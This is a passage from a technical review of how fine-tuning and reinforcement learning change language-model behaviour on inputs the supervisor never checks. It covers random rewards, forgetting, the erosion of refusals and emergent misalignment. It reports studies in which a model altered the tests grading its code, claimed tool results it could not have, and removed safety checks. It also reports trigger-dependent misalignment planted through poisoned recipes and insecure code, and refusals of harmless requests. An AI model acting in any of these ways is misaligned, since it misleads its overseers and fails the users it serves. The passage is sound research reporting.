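The loss therefore favors a student that recognizes the blind spot, but such a student learns to give uncertain answers there, not confidently wrong ones. If the blind spot is hard to recognize, the student keeps its right answers. To tell this case from a blind guess, an experimenter can test what the student knew before fine-tuning, since questions that are hard for a supervisor are often hard for the student too.

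Reinforcement learning can also tolerate a large share of uninformative rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty answer checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use a simple measure of how much a checker's rewards reveal:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers it accepts) − (share of right answers it rejects)

J is the difference between the average reward for a right answer and for a wrong one. An accurate checker has J = 1, and a checker that flips a coin or accepts everything has J = 0. If errors are random, theory predicts that the student learns more slowly as J gets smaller and drifts without direction when J is zero.

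One of the surveyed studies reversed the rewards on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), so that wrong answers to those questions were rewarded. The score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. With accurate rewards, it reached 75.85%. When the rewards were reversed on 50% of questions, the model did not learn.

Reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions is equivalent to rewarding a random fifth of the questions correctly and tossing a coin for each of the others to decide whether right or wrong answers earn the reward. Accurate rewards on a fifth of the questions can therefore give a student model most of the improvement it would get from fully accurate rewards, if nothing distinguishes those questions from the others. In a real blind spot, the accurately rewarded questions usually do differ from the rest.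 J also does not fully predict the outcome, because another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed in the same study with only 30% of the rewards reversed.

### Random rewards that raise test scores

A student can improve when trained with rewards whose J is zero, even though it should have nothing to learn from them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with coin-flip rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, initially 49.4%, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were accurate.

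Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 produce advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in an answer, and a negative one lowers it. When coin flips determine the rewards, the advantages average zero for every kind of answer. The expected update is therefore zero, apart from the effect of a feature called clipping, but each actual update still changes the weights.

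If most of the answers rewarded at random are correct, most of those penalized are correct too, and the effects cancel. Rewarding mostly correct answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that set Qwen2.5-Math apart and found that it often wrote Python code while working out an answer, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%.

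If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, this change would account for a gain of about 10 points, or nearly half the total. The researchers also tested the habit directly by making models begin every answer with a sentence saying they would use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. The habit therefore helps the Qwen model, and a training procedure that strengthened existing habits would improve its score without teaching it any mathematics. These results don't explain why random rewards would strengthen a habit.

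### Clipping

Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, a rule that discourages any one batch of answers from changing the model too much. For each token in an answer, GRPO divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The token's gradient becomes zero once this ratio exceeds 1.2 if the answer has a positive advantage, or once it falls below 0.8 if the advantage is negative.

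With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while R is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones, so clipping pulls tokens back toward their earlier probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so nothing pulls it back when it rises. Over many updates, the model relies more on what it was already likely to write.

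In the experiments, average token probability rose when clipping was on and stayed roughly constant when it was off. Without clipping, random rewards also produced no reliable improvement, though some individual runs reached high accuracy. Two of the three ways of removing clipping also meant one-eighth as many updates, which could itself have reduced the effect. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper. In a February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and add that the gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

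Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it is not a meaningful learning signal. They agree that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, but find that this is not enough to improve accuracy. That is partly compatible with Shao and colleagues' account, in which clipping strengthens every model's habits and helps only if those habits are good. The two groups disagree about whether clipping causes the gains at all, and the successful runs without it suggest that it is at least not always necessary.

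### Memorized test questions

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest word for word, and how often it gave the right answer to the incomplete problem. LiveMathBench is a newer set of problems.

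| Model and test | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |

This is strong evidence that many of the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. It doesn't show that random rewards work by making the model recall memorized answers, so Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Accurate rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar contrast on the AIME, a mathematics competition. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but such gains largely vanished on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models. Each year has only 30 problems, so this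 comparison is rough.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the model. They tracked perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problem and answer. For Llama, both rose. They also traced the retrieval of memorized answers to the middle layers, and could strengthen or suppress it by rescaling particular neurons there. However, rewards for wrong answers depend on what the correct answer is, so unlike coin flips, they carry information.

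Part of the gain may be an artifact of a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when they presented the problems in its official chat format, and that training mostly restored the score it had without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting alone.

Memorization and clipping are compatible explanations, since clipping could make a model return more often to answers it has memorized. But the failure on new arithmetic doesn't prove that memorization explains everything on MATH-500, because long calculations may not benefit from the habits that help with other problems. On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues saw a small gain that they don't attribute to memorization, because the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest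 that the model learned to format its solutions better or to use an ability it already had.

### Model strength and the choice of prompts

Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well, which is evidence against explanations specific to Qwen2.5-Math. They propose that the effect depends on how strong the model already is. A model that usually answers correctly produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded at random, so random rewards do it less damage. This could explain why strong models don't get much worse, but it explains less well why they improve. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and others in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

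The effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 math problems or 10,000 prompts from chatbot conversations. Training on the math problems improved the model's math scores. Training on the chatbot prompts produced little improvement on one math test and lowered its score on another. Clay and colleagues argue that a model trained on a narrow set of problems mostly repeats, and so reinforces, a few good habits, whereas one trained on broad prompts reinforces arbitrary behavior. The two sets also differed greatly in size, so breadth may not be the only cause.

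### Random rewards at different stages of pretraining

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's response to random rewards changes as it learns. They took checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2 7B's development and trained each one further on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also proved that independent coin-flip rewards carry no information about correctness, since replacing the answer key would not change the probability of any training run.

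Early in pretraining, accurate rewards raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points, and random rewards by 0.5. At the end of pretraining, the model answered only 2.5% of the problems correctly, but accurate rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. The next phase, mid-training, uses more carefully selected data. Near its start, the model's accuracy was 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

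Even an accurate reward carries no information if the model never earns it, because a group of answers with equal rewards has advantages of zero. Clay and colleagues saw this when they rewarded models for producing an exact movie quotation. One model that produced it about 3.5% of the time at first began to improve after 40 steps, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. Rewards for partial progress can solve this problem. Rare success may partly explain why the early copies of OLMo-2 did not improve, but it can't be the whole reason, because two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with accurate rewards.

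Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the answers explains the effect of random rewards by training two copies of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from mid-training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the pretraining copy wrote the answers, it gained 0.6 points and the mid-training copy gained 4.5. When the mid-training copy wrote them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Both copies saw the same wrong answers rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference between them. It may still help explain ordinary training, in which each model learns from its own answers.

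In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the score of a mid-training copy of the model rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. With random tokens alone, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to have drawn out ways of answering math problems that training could then reinforce by chance. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the gain, since the test problems were newly generated.

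The improvement was unreliable. Of the eight runs that produced the average gain of 26.8 points, four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%. Across twelve mid-training copies, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three.

Random changes can produce an average gain of this kind without any tendency toward right answers. Suppose a single logit determined the model's accuracy, and random training moved it up or down by 3 with equal probability. Accuracy would go from 13.5% to either about 76% or less than 1%, for an average gain of about 25 points, because accuracy that starts near zero can rise much further than it can fall. The same moves would lower the frequency of a habit that starts at 65% to an average of 53%. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the repeated rise in Qwen2.5-Math's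 use of code, and a bias such as clipping is more plausible.

Mao and colleagues report the best of several runs as well as the averages, but picking the best run requires the true answers. A supervisor lacks those answers in its blind spot, so it could not tell a run that reached 77.5% from one that had not improved.

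## When unchecked behavior gets worse

Random rewards can change a model's behavior because they still update its weights. An input with no label produces no update, so a lack of correction alone doesn't change behavior. If a student's behavior on unlabeled inputs gets worse during fine-tuning, something else must be causing the decline.

Missing correction still matters, because an unchecked input has no label of its own to undo damage, but something has to disturb its answer first. Training on other tasks may overwrite it, penalties on wrong answers may shift probability in unwanted directions, and weight decay or random noise may wear it away. (A reward that conflicts with good behavior can also cause a decline.)

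### Interference between tasks

Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training *catastrophic forgetting*. Its best-known cause is interference, in which updates for one task overwrite weights that another task depends on. This happened on a small scale in the two-weight student, when training on a correct label for one input made a previously correct answer on another input wrong.

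Safety training is especially easy to damage in this way. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions could weaken its refusals of harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations researchers have since proposed. For example, safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or the model may slip back toward the behavior it learned from its much larger pretraining data.

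In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how little harmless training it takes to make a model less safe. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and counted unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. Training on 100 examples took only 25 updates.

| Version of the model | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples, all weights trained | After 100 examples, LoRA | After 5,000 examples, LoRA |
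|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The standard model also lost 14 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the training damaged more than refusals. The results for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, are better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because its unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64% while its MMLU score fell by less than 5 points.

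Choosing training examples whose gradients are unlike those of harmful data reduces the damage somewhat, but most of it remains, which suggests that similarity to harmful data is not the only cause. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of explicitly harmful training data. The rate of unsafe answers was then 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second selection method gave rates of 62% to 71%, and for one version of the model its examples did more damage than random ones.

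The researchers conclude that after training on harmless examples, the model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer responds by refusing. Replacing the final layer's activations with those from the model before this training restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage is, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word. The recovery experiments are more convincing. Starting each answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%.

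Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, so the model must have retained this knowledge. The harmless examples showed the model complying with every request and included no refusals to counter this. Compliance seems to have spread from harmless requests to harmful ones.

### Human-written data and misaligned personas

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied two kinds of decline that look similar on a misalignment test but seem to have different causes. In the first, fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately bad advice or insecure code produced emergent misalignment.

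To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful training, then strengthened or weakened each one to test its effect on behavior. The most influential feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

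The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the bad examples, but it also brings out the character's behavior on other subjects. The feature for such a character became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the misalignment test detected nothing. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

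The feature doesn't explain all of the results. Models trained on insecure code misbehaved differently from models trained on bad advice, and other features, many related to sarcasm, also had an effect. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' objection that harmful datasets do not all produce the same general misalignment.

The second kind of decline came from training on harmless data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, it became mildly misaligned and incoherent within 5 to 10 steps. One model, trained on harmless Python functions, gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent ones 8%. When asked how to keep a neighbor off the lawn, it suggested urinating on the lawn every morning, after first suggesting polite requests and a sign.

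The researchers doubt that this is emergent misalignment. Misalignment and incoherence rose together, and among models below an incoherence threshold, misalignment was under 1% for every dataset. Datasets with harmful or faulty content did only slightly more damage than harmless ones, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the human data before training, both problems shrank, even though many of its changes were hard to notice. This suggests some of the damage came from training the model on text it would not have written itself.

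Harmless data can also make an existing fault worse. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, including some that recommended suicide to users asking about ordinary problems. Fine-tuning it on harmless human data as much as tripled that rate, mostly by producing more of the same kinds of answers. The researchers did not find out why this happened or whether it happens in other models.

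### Penalizing wrong answers

Training sometimes lowers the probability of a bad answer without rewarding a specific replacement. Probabilities must add up to one, so the total probability of the other answers rises. Ren and Sutherland identified a *squeezing effect*, in which the answer that is already most likely gains the most probability.

Let z be the logits of the possible answers and p their probabilities. If a training step of size η lowers the log-probability of answer m, the logits change by

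Δz_m = −η(1 − p_m)

Δz_v = η p_v, for every other answer v

Each alternative gets a boost proportional to its current probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same rule for reinforcement learning, and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a case of the rich getting richer. The table shows one step with η = 1, applied only to the logits.

| Answer | Before | After penalizing D | After penalizing A |
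|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 79.4% | 58.2% |
| B | 25% | 18.1% | 36.0% |
| C | 4% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Penalizing D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but A gains more than nine points because B and C also lose probability. If B is correct, penalizing the wrong answer D therefore makes the model less accurate. Penalizing A avoids this problem because B, C and D all gain probability. *SPS* (2026) likewise finds that this effect, called squeezing, typically occurs when the penalized answer was already unlikely.

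This happens easily in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies by raising the probability of the preferred reply and lowering that of the rejected one. If the model didn't generate the pairs itself, the rejected reply may already have a very low probability. Ren uses squeezing to explain why long training with DPO can lower the probability of even the preferred replies. In reinforcement learning, training penalizes answers that the model itself produces. The model would write D only 1% of the time, so D would seldom be penalized.

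The kernel can carry these changes to unchecked inputs. Squeezing makes the model give its default answer there more reliably, which helps if that answer is correct but makes it harder to correct if it is wrong. If the model always gives its single most likely answer, making that answer more likely has no visible effect.

Rewarding a model on some inputs can also make it more confident on others. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) measured how similar each of two models' final internal features were across different inputs, and found average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. When features point in similar directions, part of the kernel makes the rewarded word more likely in nearly every context, including ones absent from training. Tomihari argues that this helps explain why models give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. The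 argument has a gap, because a word that is likely in one context may be unlikely in another, where raising its probability would make the model less certain.

### Weight decay and noise

Many training procedures shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called *weight decay*. If the learning rate is 10⁻⁵ and the decay setting is 0.1, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − 10⁻⁶. After 10,000 steps, a weight that no gradient has touched has shrunk to

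(1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.990

of its original size, a loss of about 1%. Halving it would take roughly 693,000 steps. If every weight in the output layer shrank by 1%, a logit of 2.2 would become 2.18, and the model's probability of yes would fall only from 0.900 to 0.898. Shrinkage in earlier layers could add to this, but language models rescale their activations between layers, which cancels much of it.

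Weight decay may have even less effect in practice. With LoRA, decay acts only on the added weights and pulls the model back toward its pretrained behavior. Some models also store weights with only two or three significant digits, so rounding erases a change of one part in a million. Weight decay is therefore a weak explanation for a decline during a short run, though it could matter in a much longer run or at a much higher learning rate.

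Random variation between batches of training examples also moves the weights. With AdamW, a weight moves by about the learning rate, here 10⁻⁵, at each step. Steps in random directions mostly cancel, so after 10,000 of them the weight has typically moved about 10⁻⁵ × √10,000 = 0.001, compared with 0.1 if they all point the same way. Weight decay would change a weight of 0.02 by only 0.0002 over the same 10,000 steps.

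Noise is therefore probably a stronger cause of change than decay in a run like this, but much weaker than a consistent push from other examples. As with random rewards, the direction of the change depends partly on where the behavior starts. Random changes will usually hurt a model that is nearly always right.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

If interference is the main danger, a training method that changes the model less should do less damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on math, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different settings, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached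 similar scores on those tasks only by losing older abilities.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, report particularly large differences between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They taught a vision-language model to solve jigsaw puzzles, then tested whether it could still locate objects in photographs from a description. Its accuracy on one such test fell from 88.8% to 88.4% with reinforcement learning, but to 6.1% with supervised fine-tuning on puzzle answers. They also trained a text model of the same size on new math problems and tested it on two older sets, GSM8K and MATH-500.

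| Training | New problems | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 84.1% | 42.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.0% | 83.4% | 55.2% |
| Supervised, answers only | 23.4% | 15.1% | 19.4% |
| Supervised, with reasoning written by GPT-4o | 35.4% | 79.9% | 50.8% |
| Supervised, with correct solutions from the reinforcement-trained model | 37.8% | 83.0% | 54.4% |

The last row shows that supervised training can also preserve old skills if the examples resemble what the model would write. Some of the largest losses probably come from changes in how the model answers rather than from lost knowledge. The vision-language model often began to answer location questions with a list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of the format the test required. A model trained on answers without reasoning may stop working through math problems. These failures matter to users, but they may be as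 easy to repair as the lost refusals.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose an explanation based on where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning it trains on answers the current model has just written. It therefore tends to strengthen good answers the model already gives, whereas supervised training may train it toward unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.1 and C with 0.4, and both A and B are right. If we keep only its correct answers, the probability of A rises to 0.83 and that of B to 0.17. The KL divergence from the original probabilities is −log 0.6, about 0.51. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses B also produces perfect accuracy, but the divergence is −log 0.1, about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at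 the perfectly accurate solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. This resembles the earlier result for linear students, except that it measures distance between outputs instead of weights.

The theorem covers only the new task, so the researchers ran experiments to test the connection between KL divergence and forgetting. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the total change in its weights explained only 34%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers chose the labels for supervised training to minimize KL divergence, the small network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

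In reinforcement learning, training on the model's own answers (on-policy data) seems to matter more for limiting forgetting than penalizing wrong answers. To separate the two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on only its own correct answers, without penalties, and it forgot about as little as with full reinforcement learning. An off-policy method that did use penalties caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

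Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised training on answers from the initial model did not prevent forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. They also constructed a simple case in which supervised training did less damage than reinforcement learning. When the model's outputs formed a single bell curve that had to move to cover a new target, supervised training lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behavior and reinforcement learning lost 0.70. Reinforcement learning did better when the model could represent old and new behavior with separate curves, which is probably more realistic.

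On-policy training doesn't require a reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put a demonstration in a model's prompt, then use the resulting predictions to train the same model without the demonstration. This gave higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Some evidence also counts against the general claim. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but on another the correlation was often reversed. Each correlation used only six training runs, so neither result is firm. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models on a series of tasks released in 2025 and found that reinforcement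 learning still caused severe forgetting. They argue that some earlier studies underestimated the problem because those studies tested skills that the models had probably practiced extensively in pretraining.

### What a KL penalty holds in place

A KL penalty directly limits how much a model's behavior changes, but it does so reliably only on the inputs where it is applied. For a yes-or-no question, one form of the penalty has the gradient p − p₀ with respect to the logit, where p and p₀ are the fine-tuned and reference models' probabilities of yes. This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with p₀ in place of the label. The penalty therefore pulls the model back toward the reference model's answer on unlabeled inputs, which would otherwise get no corrective gradient, but it pulls just as strongly when that answer is wrong.

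In ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty applies only to prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues found that this penalty did not prevent forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. Chen, Razin and colleagues saw little difference in forgetting with and without it, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The penalty worked better in Soligo and colleagues' medical experiments, where it covered the behavior they wanted to preserve.

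A theorem by Luo and colleagues shows why the choice of inputs matters. If B is the range of possible rewards on an old task and H is the maximum length of an answer, then

change in average reward ≤ B √(HD/2)

where D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's inputs. With B = 1, H = 200 and D = 0.0001, the average reward can change by at most 0.1. With D = 0.01, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. D on the current task can be small while D on the old one is large, so a penalty on the current task provides no such guarantee unless the two are similar.

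Mixing old examples back into the training data is another way to preserve behavior. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of supervised training, the share of old examples in the data determines how much probability the old behavior keeps. If the old examples have correct labels, their inputs are checked again. This isn't possible in a blind spot, because the supervisor has no reliable labels to reuse there.

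### When unchecked behavior improves

The same spread that damages unchecked behavior can also improve it. In the math experiment, reinforcement learning raised one model's MATH-500 score by nearly 13 points without training on that test, but a larger model's score fell by about 2 points.

Wang and colleagues repaired a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They trained it on secure code, and after 35 steps it gave misaligned answers to 0.1% of general questions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that 30 steps, or 120 examples, were enough. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, with a misalignment rate of 0.5%. Neither dataset contained corrections for the test questions. However, some kinds of misbehavior did not return to their original level within 180 steps, and the model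 trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained with reinforcement learning to solve programming problems under different graders. One grader did not detect when the model altered the tests meant to check its code. Because this grader rewarded the cheating, that copy cheated about 80% of the time by the end of training. It also became more likely to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks in simulated tasks. In the other copy, a stricter grader kept cheating near zero, and both of these other behaviors declined during training.

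A correction can also improve one group of unchecked inputs while making another worse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* added 1,000 refusal examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of new harmful requests, but also over 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The kernel between the two kinds of request was high throughout training. The paper therefore trained the model to represent them differently before teaching it to refuse, which reduced the unnecessary refusals while preserving most of the safety benefit.

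The table gives the expected direction of change for each condition, assuming the others stay the same.

| Condition | Expected change on unchecked inputs |
|---|---|
| No update affects the weights that the input relies on | None |
| Harmless fine-tuning without examples of the old behavior | Often worse, especially for refusals |
| Training on text very unlike the model's own | Often worse |
| Narrow bad examples, or rewards for undetected cheating | Worse, sometimes on unrelated subjects |
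| Penalties on answers that are already unlikely | More confidence in the default answer, whether right or wrong |
| Weight decay in a short run | Almost none |
| Random noise in the updates | Usually small; worse if performance starts high |
| Training on the model's own current answers | Usually less change than with ordinary supervised training |
| A KL penalty on the same or very similar inputs | Little change, including to mistakes |
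| A KL penalty only on the current task | Uncertain on other tasks |
| Correct examples that share relevant features with the input | Often better, but worse where the right answer differs |

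## When correction does not reach every context

Wang and colleagues judged their repairs by how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions. A model can pass such a test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples it was trained on. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced such models in several ways and named the pattern in *Conditional misalignment*. For example, a model trained on insecure code may endorse extreme views or give harmful advice on other subjects, but almost only when something in the prompt looks like code.

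### Poison in the fish recipes

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues generated poisonous recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes (baked cod with oleander leaves, for example) and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions often used to detect emergent misalignment, and a sea-related version of each. The table shows the three questions the paper highlights, for GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes.

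| Subject of the question | Sea-related version | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea-related version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| A dinner party with historical figures | a seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored | on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |

These rates are low, and with 100 answers per question, 1.4% may come from a single answer. But misaligned answers became more common as the share of poisonous recipes grew, and GPT-4.1 showed a larger effect. GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, even with 10% poisonous recipes, so its bad behavior did not depend entirely on mention of the sea.

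The training data showed the model behaving well whenever a dish contained no fish, and it included no safe fish recipes. The model extended both patterns to subjects unrelated to cooking, such as money and boredom, even though no recipe demonstrated how to answer questions about them.

The effect was larger when the good and bad examples looked less alike. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chats in which GPT-4.1 had written helpful and harmless answers. They tested the resulting models with and without an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string. Without the instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With the instruction, it gave them 22.3% of the time at 20% insecure code and 25.0% at 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates with the instruction were 31.2% and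 43.3%.

These results are mixed evidence for the idea that training avoids solutions with a gate. Soligo and colleagues found that adding good advice on other subjects to training data containing bad medical advice did not confine the bad advice to medicine, yet adding a small share of ordinary chat to insecure code almost confined the code's effects to code-like prompts. Code's distinctive format may make it easier to separate from chat than one kind of advice is from another.

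### Repairing a model with chat examples

In the mixtures, the models kept learning the bad behavior from insecure code throughout training. Another experiment is more informative about missing correction because the harmful and corrective training happened in separate stages. Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code alone, which made them broadly misaligned. They then fine-tuned the misaligned models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the good chat examples. This second stage included no coding tasks, so those inputs no longer received any labels, good or bad.

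More chat examples reduced misalignment on both ordinary and code-like prompts. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions (about 0.1% in the run the paper examines most closely). When told to answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, and the clearest failures were on two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

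A rate of 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, with 100 answers each, from three training runs). According to the paper, this is ten times the rate for ordinary prompts, which would mean about one misaligned answer there. These counts alone would be weak evidence that the repair had missed something, but the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model that the researchers trained on up to about 43,000 chat examples. It also appeared when they took the chat prompts from a different dataset, and when they used other cues, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

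The repair reached code-like prompts, though incompletely. In earlier work, training GPT-4o on insecure code alone led it to give misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions and 65% of questions that evoked coding. If those figures are comparable, the chat examples also removed more than 99% of the misalignment in the code context, without any labels from that context.

Other repairs have left much more misalignment in place. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which models became misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat prompts then eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests. But on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent, up to 70% of the misalignment remained, which an evaluator testing only in conversation would have missed.

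The GPT-4o result can be explained without assuming that the model acted strategically. Both stages trained it to imitate fixed answers, so representing what a supervisor could judge would not have improved its training performance. The bad behavior returned when prompts shared a code-like format with the bad examples, and a supervisor could have read those answers as easily as any others. A model can therefore behave well in one context and badly in another without representing its supervisor at all.

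But the bad behavior in the code context came from bad labels used there earlier in training. The lack of correction in the second stage explains only why some of that behavior survived.

### Why it matters when the good examples arrive

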